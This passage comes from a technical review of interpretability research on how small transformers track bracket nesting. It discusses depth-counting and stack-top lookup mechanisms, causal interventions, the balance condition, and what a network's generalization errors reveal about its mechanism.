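Researchers have come close to running test (a). Bhattamishra and colleagues raised the depth while keeping the range of lengths fixed, but individual strings could still differ in length. Valle and Reid fixed the length exactly, but their networks had to write out a path through the whole string, which takes more than one count and one lookup. The repeated-pair strings in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* are nearly suitable for test (b), but the study measures accuracy on them without separating the count from the lookup.

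Test (c) has been used only as a training method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* applied random shifts during training, not to a trained network to see what fails. Nobody appears to have run test (e) on a bracket network.

The most direct evidence that the depth count can break comes from transformers trained on Python code. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the models' weights to be zero during training so that they could trace the few remaining connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In one task, the model had to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two.

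The part of the model that predicted the double closing bracket worked in three steps. The embedding of an opening square bracket switched on a detector. An attention head with almost uniform weights then averaged the detector's output over the context, and the size of this average served as the depth. A later head made the double closing bracket more likely if the average was above a fixed threshold.

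Gao and colleagues could predict a failure because the threshold did not change with length. Counting only the list's own tokens, one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives the same average as two in 20, so the model should process a long nested list as if it were flat. When they made the lists longer, the model stopped predicting the double bracket, even when they tested the complete model instead of the traced part. The same inputs also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar capability.

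This experiment is similar to test (b), with list elements in place of bracket pairs. It is good evidence that dilution can break a trained network's count, because the researchers identified the average before they designed the inputs. But with a single bracket type and only two depths, the model never had to look up which bracket was open, so the experiment doesn't show whether the count or the lookup would fail first in a network that needs both.

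### Hiding the stack top from the lookup

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* intervenes on both the depth count and the bracket lookup, in networks that need both. The main two-layer networks had learned position vectors and widths of 16, 32 or 64, and were trained on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10). Further networks of width 64 were trained on four harder languages, with 200,000 strings each. At closing brackets, the second-layer head of these networks put about 98 per cent or more of its attention on the stack top, compared with the 1 to 2 per cent that equal attention to every token would have put there.

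The researchers then hid the stack top from this head by setting that token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. In the networks for the four harder languages, this cut long-distance accuracy by an average of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding a randomly chosen token cut it by only 0.014.

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the stack top hidden | Accuracy from guessing the type |
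|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

With the stack top hidden, the networks did no better than guessing among the bracket types. The type of a distant bracket must therefore reach the prediction only through this connection. The comparison with random tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random token normally receives almost no attention and hiding it can hardly matter. If the random choice could include the stack top, it would land there about 1.4 per cent of the time, which alone would account for the drop of 0.014.

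A second experiment located the step in the network. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong partner, then copied internal vectors from the unchanged run into the changed one. Copying the vector at the closing bracket had no effect before second-layer attention and fully restored the correct answer after it. The researchers point out that full recovery is guaranteed after that layer's attention, because the remaining computation repeats the unchanged run. The lack of recovery earlier is more informative, since it shows that the opening bracket's type had not yet reached the closing bracket's position. The two strings had the same depth throughout, so the experiment cannot show where the network uses depth.

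### Removing depth after the lookup

The study fitted a linear probe to read depth from the network's vectors, then removed the direction the probe found. Removing it did not lower long-distance accuracy on the harder languages. The researchers conclude that the network encodes depth but does not use it for prediction.

They fitted the probes to vectors from the final block and apparently removed the depth directions there too. By that stage, second-layer attention has already selected a bracket. In the two-layer construction, the network needs depth to form the queries and keys, and afterwards only to decide whether it is legal to open another bracket or end the string. Long-distance accuracy doesn't measure either decision, so a network that followed the construction exactly would also lose no accuracy if depth were removed from its final vectors.

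The lookup needs depth or an equivalent signal. The prefixes `(){{}` and `({{}}` both have `(` at position 1, `{` at position 3 and `}` at position 5, but the stack top is the bracket at position 3 in the first and the bracket at position 1 in the second. A head that compared only tokens and positions would rank these two brackets in the same order both times, so it would be wrong about one of the prefixes. To get both right, it needs information about the brackets in between, which the first layer has to collect. The first layer could supply a depth count, or it could in principle mark the brackets that have already closed. The networks were almost perfect, so some signal of this kind must have reached the head.

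The study's own check on the type of the stack top casts further doubt on its method. The researchers removed a direction that encoded this type from the same vectors, and accuracy fell far less than when they hid the stack top from attention. They interpret this as evidence that the network uses the type in the attention pattern instead of in the vectors. But the network computes its output from those vectors, so they must contain the type for the prediction to be correct. A code for 20 types can span up to 19 dimensions, in which case removing one direction leaves most of it in place. If the method barely detects information that the network certainly uses, finding no effect of depth is weak evidence that the network doesn't use depth.

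The study also removed directions that encode distance in the nesting tree, which is the number of levels up and down from one bracket to another. Removing two of these directions from the 64 did not reduce accuracy, while removing two random ones reduced it by about 20 percentage points. With eight directions removed, the drops were 1.5 and 48.5 points. The final prediction therefore makes little use of the directions that carry distance, probably because it relies on others for the bracket type. This result, too, concerns the end of the computation, after the head has found the bracket.

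*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports the opposite result from a similar operation. Its one-layer networks predict the legal next tokens in strings where each bracket type only has to balance on its own. Removing the main depth direction from the final vectors reduced whole-string accuracy to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

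The two results differ because the tasks differ. When each type balances separately, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for that type is above zero, so the output depends directly on depth and there is no stack top to find. In a Dyck language with 20 types, the closing bracket depends on the type that the lookup has retrieved. Both results fit the rule that removing information from the final vectors hurts performance only if the output still needs that information. The study of separately balanced brackets passed the altered vectors straight to the output step without rerunning the network, and it suggests intervening in the middle of the network next.

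### Removing directions from the queries and keys

An appendix to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* addresses the question more directly. The researchers translated the directions found by a probe into the space of queries and keys, removed them there, and let the network recompute its attention. Attention to the stack top, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 with 16 and by 0.89 with 32. Altering only the queries or only the keys also did damage. The researchers conclude that these directions take part in the lookup, a more cautious position than their main finding that depth and distance have no causal role.

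This doesn't prove that the head matches depths. The study gives no figures for removing the same number of random directions from the queries and keys, and random removal was very damaging elsewhere in the same networks. Removing 32 of the head's 64 dimensions should also cause some loss whatever they encode. These dimensions may not even represent depth. The depth probe is a single linear formula that picks out one direction, while the distance probe uses up to 32, so the larger spaces probably come from the distance probe. The probes also learned their directions from the network's final vectors, but second-layer queries and keys come from the first layer's output, where depth may be encoded differently.

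A cleaner experiment would fit the depth probe to the first layer's output, remove only the probe's direction from the queries and keys, and compare the result with that of removing random directions of equal size. If attention then moved to brackets at other depths, rather than to older brackets at the same depth, the head was evidently matching brackets by depth.

The answer could also vary between networks. When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, one network reached similar accuracy with specialized attention in the first layer instead of the second. Judging by the two prefixes above, first-layer attention cannot always pick out the stack top, because its input contains only tokens and positions. That network must have relied partly on some other mechanism, which the study does not identify.

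A small experiment on English sentences produced a similar exception. Four networks had to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, hiding the subject from second-layer attention cut accuracy by about half, to the level of guessing. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers hid the subject in both layers. A small drop after masking one layer of a bracket network might likewise mean only that the lookup happens in the other layer.

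### A probe that meets new depths and a model that does

The study reports a long-distance accuracy of at least 0.994 on two sets it calls out-of-distribution, one of longer strings and one of deeper strings. But these strings seem to have been new only to the probes, so the result may not show that the networks solved the problem on which most others fail.

For the length test, the appendix describes training on 759 strings of up to 64 tokens and testing on 124 strings of 128 tokens or more. For the depth test, it describes training on 567 strings with a maximum depth of 4 or less and testing on 288 with a maximum depth of 8 or more. Each pair fits within the 1,000 strings that the researchers used for their probes. The network was trained on 10,000 strings of 22 to 512 tokens, from a language that allows depth 10.

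The average lengths confirm that the counts do not describe the network's training set, whose strings averaged 146.5 tokens. If only 759 of those 10,000 strings had up to 64 tokens and only 124 had 128 or more, the other 9,117 would have had 65 to 127. The average could not then exceed 127, even if every string were as long as its group allows. The 1,000 held-out test strings averaged 51.9 tokens, which is compatible with the counts.

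The position vectors support the same conclusion. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, learned position vectors did badly on longer strings, so 99.4 per cent accuracy on strings at least twice as long as any in training would be very surprising. It would be unremarkable if the network had trained on strings of up to 512 tokens. The result therefore can't be used to judge how the network handles depths or lengths absent from its training.

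The splits test whether a probe fitted on short or shallow strings still works on longer or deeper ones. The depth probe did not work well on either. The correlation between its predictions and the true depth was 0.38 on the deeper strings and 0.18 on the longer ones. On the longer strings, its squared error was about three times that of always guessing the average depth, and more flexible and more restricted versions of the probe also did no better than that guess. Yet the network matched at least 99.4 per cent of the long-distance brackets in these same strings.

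A probe can thus fail on strings that the network handles well. One possible reason is that depth and position are related in short strings, so the probe may rely on a mixture of the two that stops working in longer strings, while the network uses a different direction. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence of a failed count. Conversely, when strings exceed the network's training depth, a probe might read the depth correctly while the head, which compares codes by dot product, still selects the wrong bracket.

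An experiment on the model would have to withhold the deep strings from the network itself. One could train it only on strings up to depth 4, test it on depth 8, and fit a new probe to the first layer's output on some of the deeper strings. If no probe could recover the depth, the count would be the likely point of failure. If a probe could recover it but attention went to the wrong bracket, the likely cause would be the lookup, or first-layer output that contains the depth in a form the lookup can't use.

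### How to supply the true depth

Test (e) would distinguish these cases more directly, because it changes the lookup's input. For depths that occur in training, a researcher can replace each depth code in a long string with the code for the same depth from a short string, where the count is reliable. The replacement must leave bracket type and position unchanged, so the researcher has to know which part of the vector encodes depth. If accuracy on the long string recovers, the count caused the errors, and if it doesn't, the lookup fails even with correct depths.

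New depths are harder because no training string provides a code for them. But the lookup only has to find the latest opening bracket with a matching code, so deeper levels can reuse codes from training. In a network trained to depth 10, depths 11 to 20 could reuse the codes of depths 1 to 10. At depth 13, the head would then find matching brackets at depths 3 and 13. The latest match is the stack top, because the string must have passed depth 3 before it opened the bracket at depth 13. Since ten is even, this reuse also preserves the odd-even signal found in *Interpretability Illusions*.

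The substitution would cause errors once the string returned to shallow levels, because old brackets at depth 13 would look like recent ones at depth 3. Only predictions at the new depths should therefore count. If the network matched brackets correctly there, its lookup would work at depths absent from training, and the fault would lie in the first layer's codes for those depths.

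## Whether a failure pattern reveals the learned mechanism

The previous section describes which strings a network with a known fault would get wrong. Researchers usually have to reason in the other direction, inferring what a network computes from its wrong answers.

One view is that errors outside the training data reveal the algorithm a network learned. Many rules agree on the training strings but disagree elsewhere, so the network's answers to unfamiliar strings show which rule it learned. The opposing view is that these answers show at most the rule, not the mechanism that computes it, because very different computations can fit the training strings equally well and then fail on the same longer or deeper strings.

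### Two rules that agree in training

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to read a complete string with one bracket type and decide whether it is valid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no prefix contain more closing brackets than opening ones.

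| String | Equal counts | Correctly nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | yes | yes | training, labelled valid |
| `(()(` | no | no | training, labelled invalid |
| `())(` | yes | no | test only |

The researchers trained 270 small causal transformers for five passes over 200,000 strings of 2 to 40 brackets. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Each combination had 15 runs with different starting weights or data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings like those in training.

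They then classified 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. A network that follows the equal-count rule accepts all of them, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects all of them. The table sorts the 90 networks of each depth by how they classified these strings.

| Layers | Accepted every test string | Followed the first bracket | Rejected at least 90% | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
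| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

The test strings clearly separate networks that looked the same on ordinary validation data. Li and colleagues conclude that rule-following is categorical because the networks' answers form clusters. The counts fit that conclusion less well, since 158 of the 270 networks are in the last column. Some of these come close to following a rule, such as the 15 three-layer networks that rejected some test strings but fewer than 10 per cent. However, only three networks in the whole population rejected every test string.

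Weight decay made the networks more consistent, but it moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule and two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. The number of heads had no significant effect. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data often changed accuracy on the test strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. A failure in one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another with the same design and data.

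The effect of layers is easier to explain, because one uniform attention head at the end of the string can compare the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, but checking the nesting rule requires the running count at every position. Yang and colleagues describe a construction for Dyck-1 in which the first layer computes B/i at each position i, where B is the number of openings minus closings so far. Its MLP then outputs ReLU(−B/i), which is positive only where closings outnumber openings. A second layer averages these error signals over the string.

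This construction would also explain why many networks only approximate the nesting rule. Suppose a string of 40 brackets starts with `)(` and is correctly nested after that. The error signal at position 1 is 1, and its average over the string is 0.025. If the `)(` comes at the end instead, the signal at position 39 is 1/39 and the average is about 0.0006. A network whose rejection threshold is slightly above zero would reject the first string but accept the second. If the partly successful networks work this way, their errors should occur mostly on strings whose only violations are late and shallow.

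### The first-symbol networks

Eighteen one-layer networks accepted every test string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. They scored about 55 per cent because about 55 per cent of the test strings begin with a closing bracket.

The networks must have used more than the first bracket, although these errors alone might suggest that they ignored the rest. On strings like those in training, a rule that checks only the first bracket accepts every valid string and half of the invalid ones, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time. The networks scored at least 99 per cent on those strings.

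Li and colleagues suggest that a circuit from early in training survived in these networks, and that later training suppressed it on familiar strings but it still determines the answer on unfamiliar ones. This explanation fits the absence of the pattern in one-layer networks with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights. Many one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule also passed through a stage with about 55 per cent accuracy on the test strings.

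A simpler possibility is that the network could accept a string only if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket. Every valid training string meets both conditions, and every invalid one has unequal counts. The counts are always equal in the test strings, so the rule's result there depends only on the first bracket. This rule reproduces all the behaviour without any suppressed circuit. It also partially checks nesting, because a string that starts with a closing bracket is never correctly nested.

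The two accounts predict the same answer for every possible string, so observing more errors can't distinguish them. That would require intervening on the model, for example by removing the first bracket's influence on a familiar string and checking whether the internal evidence for "valid" changes. If the circuit is suppressed on familiar strings, removing that influence should have little effect.

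### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues make the main theoretical case against inferring a mechanism from behaviour, or even from attention patterns. They consider two-layer transformers with a "minimal first layer", whose output at each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and the nesting depth. The vector e([, d) is this layer's output for an opening square bracket that raises the depth to d, and e(], d − 1) is its output for the matching closing bracket, which lowers the depth to d − 1.

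For such a network to predict optimally at every length, a matching pair of brackets must cancel out in the second layer. Once a pair has closed, the bracket types inside it no longer affect which closing bracket is legal. If a closed pair leaves even a small contribution in the attention average, repeating the pair enough times will make these contributions outweigh that of the stack top. Wen and colleagues compare this to the pumping lemma, a standard argument about regular languages in which one repeats part of a string.

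Suppose the stack top contributes 1 in favour of the right closing bracket, and each closed pair leaves 0.01 in favour of a wrong one. A training string of fewer than 28 tokens contains at most 13 pairs, so the leftovers add up to at most 0.13 and cause no error. A prefix of 450 tokens can contain over 200 pairs, whose leftovers add up to more than 2. The network then predicts the wrong bracket, although the leftovers barely affected its training loss.

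Cancellation restricts the attention scores. Let a closing bracket at the current position give score a to an earlier opening bracket and score b to that bracket's partner, and let v and w be the two brackets' value vectors. Apart from the softmax denominator, which they share, the pair contributes

exp(a) · v + exp(b) · w.

The values v and w are the same whichever position attends to them. The sum can therefore be zero from every position only if the ratio exp(a)/exp(b) is always the same, which means that a − b must be the same too. In symbols, the balance condition is

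(e([, d) − e(], d − 1))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(}, d′) − e(>, d″)) = 0,

where the matrices W_K and W_Q produce keys and queries. The first bracket of the formula contains the matching pair, and the last contains any two closing brackets that might attend to it, at depths d′ and d″. The formula requires both to see the same difference in score between the two halves of the pair.

### Why the attention need not look like a stack

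Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all the score differences are zero. A network can then track the open brackets with its value vectors alone. Each opening bracket adds a vector for its type and level, and the matching closing bracket subtracts the same vector. After `([]{`, the square pair has cancelled, and the sum contains a round bracket at level 1 and a curly one at level 2. The MLP finds the deepest occupied level and predicts `}`. This is the same calculation as keeping a separate count for each type and level in a C-RASP program, and the network's attention pattern does not reflect the nesting at all.

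Many non-uniform patterns work too. With two bracket types and a depth bound of 4, there are eight kinds of closing bracket (two types at depths 0 to 3). For each of these, the head computes scores for 16 kinds of bracket, making 128 scores in total. The balance condition removes at most 56 degrees of freedom. Adding the same number to all the scores from one position has no effect after softmax, which removes eight more and leaves at least 64. The condition fixes the difference in score within each matching pair, but the head can weight the pairs relative to one another in any way, and differently from each position.

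A head that looks up the stack top by depth violates the condition if it uses ordinary softmax. In the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues, a closing bracket at depth 3 gives a higher attention score to another closing bracket at depth 3 than to an opening bracket at depth 4, and a closing bracket at depth 4 reverses that order. No fixed pair of value vectors can cancel in both cases. The construction avoids this problem because its hard attention gives closed pairs no weight.

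Wen and colleagues also found this variety in trained networks. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 tokens. Every network correctly predicted at least 97 per cent of the tested closing brackets in new strings from the training distribution. The researchers then compared 40 networks of each kind, which differed only in their random starting weights, on the prefix `[[[[]]]](((())))`. They measured the difference between two networks by squaring the gap between their attention weights at each pair of positions and adding up the squares.

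| Networks | Average difference in attention |
|---|---|
| Standard, with a linear positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without a positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer, separate code for each type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

The standard networks resembled one another only slightly more than random patterns did. Those with a fixed first layer were far more alike, so much of the variety seems to come from what the first layer learns. But even with that layer fixed, the second layer's pattern changed with the learning rate and the code for depth, and most patterns did not look like a stack.

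Networks with different attention patterns can still use the same algorithm. For example, two networks can both cancel matching pairs but weight the pairs differently. The result is therefore stronger evidence against inferring a mechanism from an attention map than against inferring a general method from errors. All the networks in this group could be cancelling matching pairs, and imperfect cancellation would make all of them fail on long strings with many closed pairs.

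Examining weights instead of attention doesn't remove the ambiguity. Wen and colleagues prove that any given transformer can be approximated by deleting individual weights from a large enough transformer with random weights. They deduce that two transformers that compute different functions can agree with pruned versions of the same large network in any single component. Inspecting only that component therefore can't show which function the whole network computes. The proof doesn't establish that training usually produces such cases, but it rules out a general guarantee for methods that inspect one weight matrix at a time.

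### Balance and longer strings

The balance condition also links a measurable internal property to a type of failure. Wen and colleagues define a network's balance violation as the average size of what matching bracket pairs leave behind, relative to the signal the network needs to predict. They measured it in networks with a minimal first layer and tested the same networks on prefixes of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length.

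Accuracy on these prefixes ranged from a little over 80 to nearly 100 per cent, and balance violation from about 0.2 to 1.6. Networks with larger violations tended to be less accurate. All the networks were accurate on short strings, so the violation helped identify which would fail on long ones.

The researchers then tried to reduce the violation directly. They placed r nested pairs in front of a training string s, with r chosen at random from 1 to 4. With r = 2 and s = `[(`, the longer string might be `(())[(`. The added pairs are complete, so a correct network should make the same predictions for s with or without them. The researchers added a term to the training loss, called a regularizer, that penalized the mean squared difference between the two sets of output scores.

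Networks trained with this term had smaller balance violations and were more accurate on the long prefixes. Because the researchers intervened in training, this is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, but it doesn't isolate balance as the cause. The extra term gives the network additional strings, up to eight tokens longer than the originals, and directly trains it to ignore a completed prefix. Either could improve generalization other than through balance, such as by changing the MLP. But strings of about 35 tokens are far shorter than 400, so longer training inputs alone seem an unlikely explanation.

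The theorem implies that a network with a minimal first layer and a non-zero balance violation must eventually fall short of optimal predictions as strings get longer. The converse does not follow, because a network that fails on long strings may have some other fault. Strict balance is necessary only for unlimited length. For a finite range of lengths, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version in which the deviation only has to stay within a bound.

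### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues found that attention can be quite a good guide to how a network generalizes when one compares many networks, even if many different attention patterns can produce the same behaviour.

They looked at attention from the end-of-string token, where the network classifies the string. A violation is a position where more brackets have closed than opened so far, such as position 3 in `())(`. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention weights separate violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both. No network had such a head in its first layer, which is consistent with the network having to compute the running count before a later layer can use it.

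Of the two-layer and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96 per cent went on to reject more than half of the test strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68 per cent had such a head. The other 32 per cent must have at least roughly followed the nesting rule, using attention that the definition of a hierarchical head did not capture. Uniform attention is one possibility, given Wen and colleagues' result.

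A harder test is to predict the behaviour of networks that were not used to fit the predictor. Li and colleagues scored three predictors by the probability that each would rank a random network from the nesting cluster above a random network from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Predictor | New networks, settings already seen | New networks, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
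| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics included how concentrated each head's attention was and how much of it went to the last tenth of the string. They did not use information about nesting, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. For settings already seen, a network's number of layers and weight decay predicted the rule better still, partly because one-layer networks never follow the nesting rule. Attention became valuable for unfamiliar settings, where layers and weight decay were little better than guessing.

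### When a good predictor is not a cause

The researchers next replaced all attention in each network with uniform attention. If a network's attention pattern implements the nesting rule, removing it should make the network accept more of the incorrectly nested strings.

Hierarchical heads come in two main types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends with more closing brackets than opening brackets, and otherwise attends to the positions without violations. All the test strings end with equal numbers of each, so a head that follows the sign-matching pattern attends to the wrong positions for finding the error.

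When attention was made uniform, networks with violation-detecting heads got worse at rejecting the test strings, while networks with sign-matching heads got better. Both types of head had been equally good predictors that a network would follow the nesting rule. So the sign-matching heads were associated with following the rule but interfered with it on these strings.

This reversal appears when the heads are classified by their attention on the test strings, where a quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to violations. When Li and colleagues instead classified the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the information available for a forecast, removing attention tended to lower accuracy for both types. The evidence that a pattern can suppress the rule it predicts is therefore weaker for the patterns used to make the forecast.

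The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A mechanism may matter on strings that break the training pattern but look unnecessary on familiar ones, where other mechanisms can replace it. To explain a failure on deep or long strings, researchers should therefore intervene on those strings, not only on the ones the network gets right.

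A similar prediction worked for English. Li and colleagues trained 79 transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that did not show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary. Attention to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which one a network moved, with a score of 0.76 on the same scale. But removing that attention pattern changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so the networks did not depend on it.

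### Translating a network into a program

A more ambitious approach is to recover the whole algorithm. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into readable programs. RASP is a family of small programming languages, including C-RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method applies to GPT-2-style networks with absolute positional encodings.

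The method first translates the transformer exactly into a program. The vector at each position starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so a first-layer attention score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The head's output splits into an average of token vectors and an average of position vectors. Each part becomes a variable in the program. Later layers split each variable again, so the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of layers.

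The next step removes variables that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations such as "attend to the same token". After each simplification, the method checks that the program still behaves like the network. Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. A match requires the same top prediction at every position where the network received a training signal.

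For small networks that generalized to longer strings, the method often recovered short programs. The programs for Dyck languages with bounded depth counted brackets. This is good evidence that some trained transformers use counting, because the researchers tested the parts of the program by intervention instead of inferring them from accuracy. The result also fits the theory, since a slightly restricted version of the language the programs are written in, with rounded values and no access to positions, can express exactly what C-RASP can.

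Decompilation failed on networks that did not generalize to longer strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more entangled mechanisms that do not correspond to a program. If so, the five tests in the previous section rest on an unjustified assumption that a failing network runs a correct algorithm with one faulty step.

A failed translation has other possible causes, though. The method replaces layer normalization with a fixed linear map, and this replacement tended to work well in networks that generalize. But several of the bracket constructions need normalization to magnify a count more as the string gets longer, which no fixed linear map can do. A network that used normalization this way, but with poorly fitted weights, could follow a simple algorithm and still fail on long strings and be hard to translate.

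The 90 per cent standard also limits what a recovered program can reveal about errors. If a network gets 95 per cent of strings right, a program could count as faithful without reproducing any of the network's mistakes. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* illustrates the danger with low-rank copies that matched their network on familiar patterns but not on new depths. A program would explain a failure convincingly if it made the same wrong predictions as the network on longer strings not used in the simplification.

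### Errors despite a working mechanism

A model can make an error even when it has learned a mechanism that favors the correct answer. Rai and colleagues found that attention heads and MLP neurons in pretrained code models contribute largely independently to the choice of closing parentheses. Some of these components, which they call sound mechanisms, are reliable over a wide range of inputs. Errors occur when faulty mechanisms, which promote wrong tokens, outweigh the sound ones.

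Suppose one sound attention head adds 3 points to the correct token and five faulty neurons add 1 point each to a wrong one. The wrong token leads by 2 points, so the model answers incorrectly. Doubling the head's output puts the correct token ahead by 1 point without adding a new mechanism. Roughly this intervention rescued models that had failed completely, without impairing their general coding ability. Before the intervention, their failure would have looked like an inability to track the parentheses.

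An earlier analysis of CodeLlama shows how easily errors can suggest a mechanism. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) tested the model on 168 prompts, each ending in an unfinished line of Python. On prompts that needed three closing parentheses, the model erred only when the prompt contained nine to eleven opening parentheses. The paper conjectures that counting the opening and closing parentheses, and subtracting one count from the other, becomes harder for the model as their number grows.

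This is plausible, and dilution of the count would produce such errors. A lookup with more competing parentheses would also produce them, as would components that respond to superficial features of longer prompts and outweigh an attention head that works correctly. The errors cannot come from an inability to represent or output three, because every prompt in the group needed three closing parentheses and the model handled those with fewer opening parentheses. The prompts that needed four closing parentheses don't provide a further check, because none contained more than eight opening parentheses.

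### What errors can and cannot establish

Errors are most informative when they contradict a hypothesis. If a network accepts `())(`, it does not enforce correct nesting, regardless of its attention patterns. Results that match a hypothesis are weaker evidence, because other mechanisms may predict the same answers. The table applies this reasoning to common inferences about bracket networks.

| Observation | Safe conclusion | What needs an intervention |
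|---|---|---|
| Two networks with equal training accuracy answer an unfamiliar string differently | they compute different functions | which internal step differs |
| Two networks make the same errors | they agree on the tested strings | whether they share a mechanism |
| Adding closed pairs changes the predicted bracket type | closed pairs still influence the prediction | whether the count, the lookup or imperfect cancellation is responsible |
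| At equal length, errors begin at the first unseen depth | greater length is not necessary for the failure | whether the depth code is missing or other components outweigh it |
| A network fails on every string of some kind | its usual output does not follow the rule there | whether it contains a mechanism that could |

Even the safe conclusions hold only if the test strings vary depth and length independently, and they apply only to the trained network that produced the errors.

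The third row is the most relevant to the rival explanations of length failure. A network that looks up the stack top and one that cancels matching pairs can both wrongly predict `]` after `(` followed by hundreds of square pairs. The square brackets take attention from the round one in the lookup network, while each pair leaves a small residue in the cancelling network. Rearranging the added pairs into nested groups, as in the previous section, would not distinguish the two networks either, because the residues may be smaller at some depths than at others.

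Hiding one bracket from the second layer would distinguish the two designs. After `({}[]`, the legal closing bracket is `)`. If a researcher prevented the final position from attending to the `}` at position 3, a lookup head would still find the round bracket and predict `)`. In a cancelling network, nothing would cancel the `{`, so the network would treat it as an open bracket at level 2 and predict `}`.

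*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports an approximate version of this test. Hiding a random token from the second layer hardly reduced accuracy. Roughly half of the hidden tokens would have been closing brackets, and hiding many of those would have caused an error in a cancelling network. The tested networks therefore seem to have used a lookup, which also fits their strong attention to the stack top. Repeating the intervention on networks that fail on longer strings, using the strings they get wrong, would show whether their errors come from a lookup or from counting.
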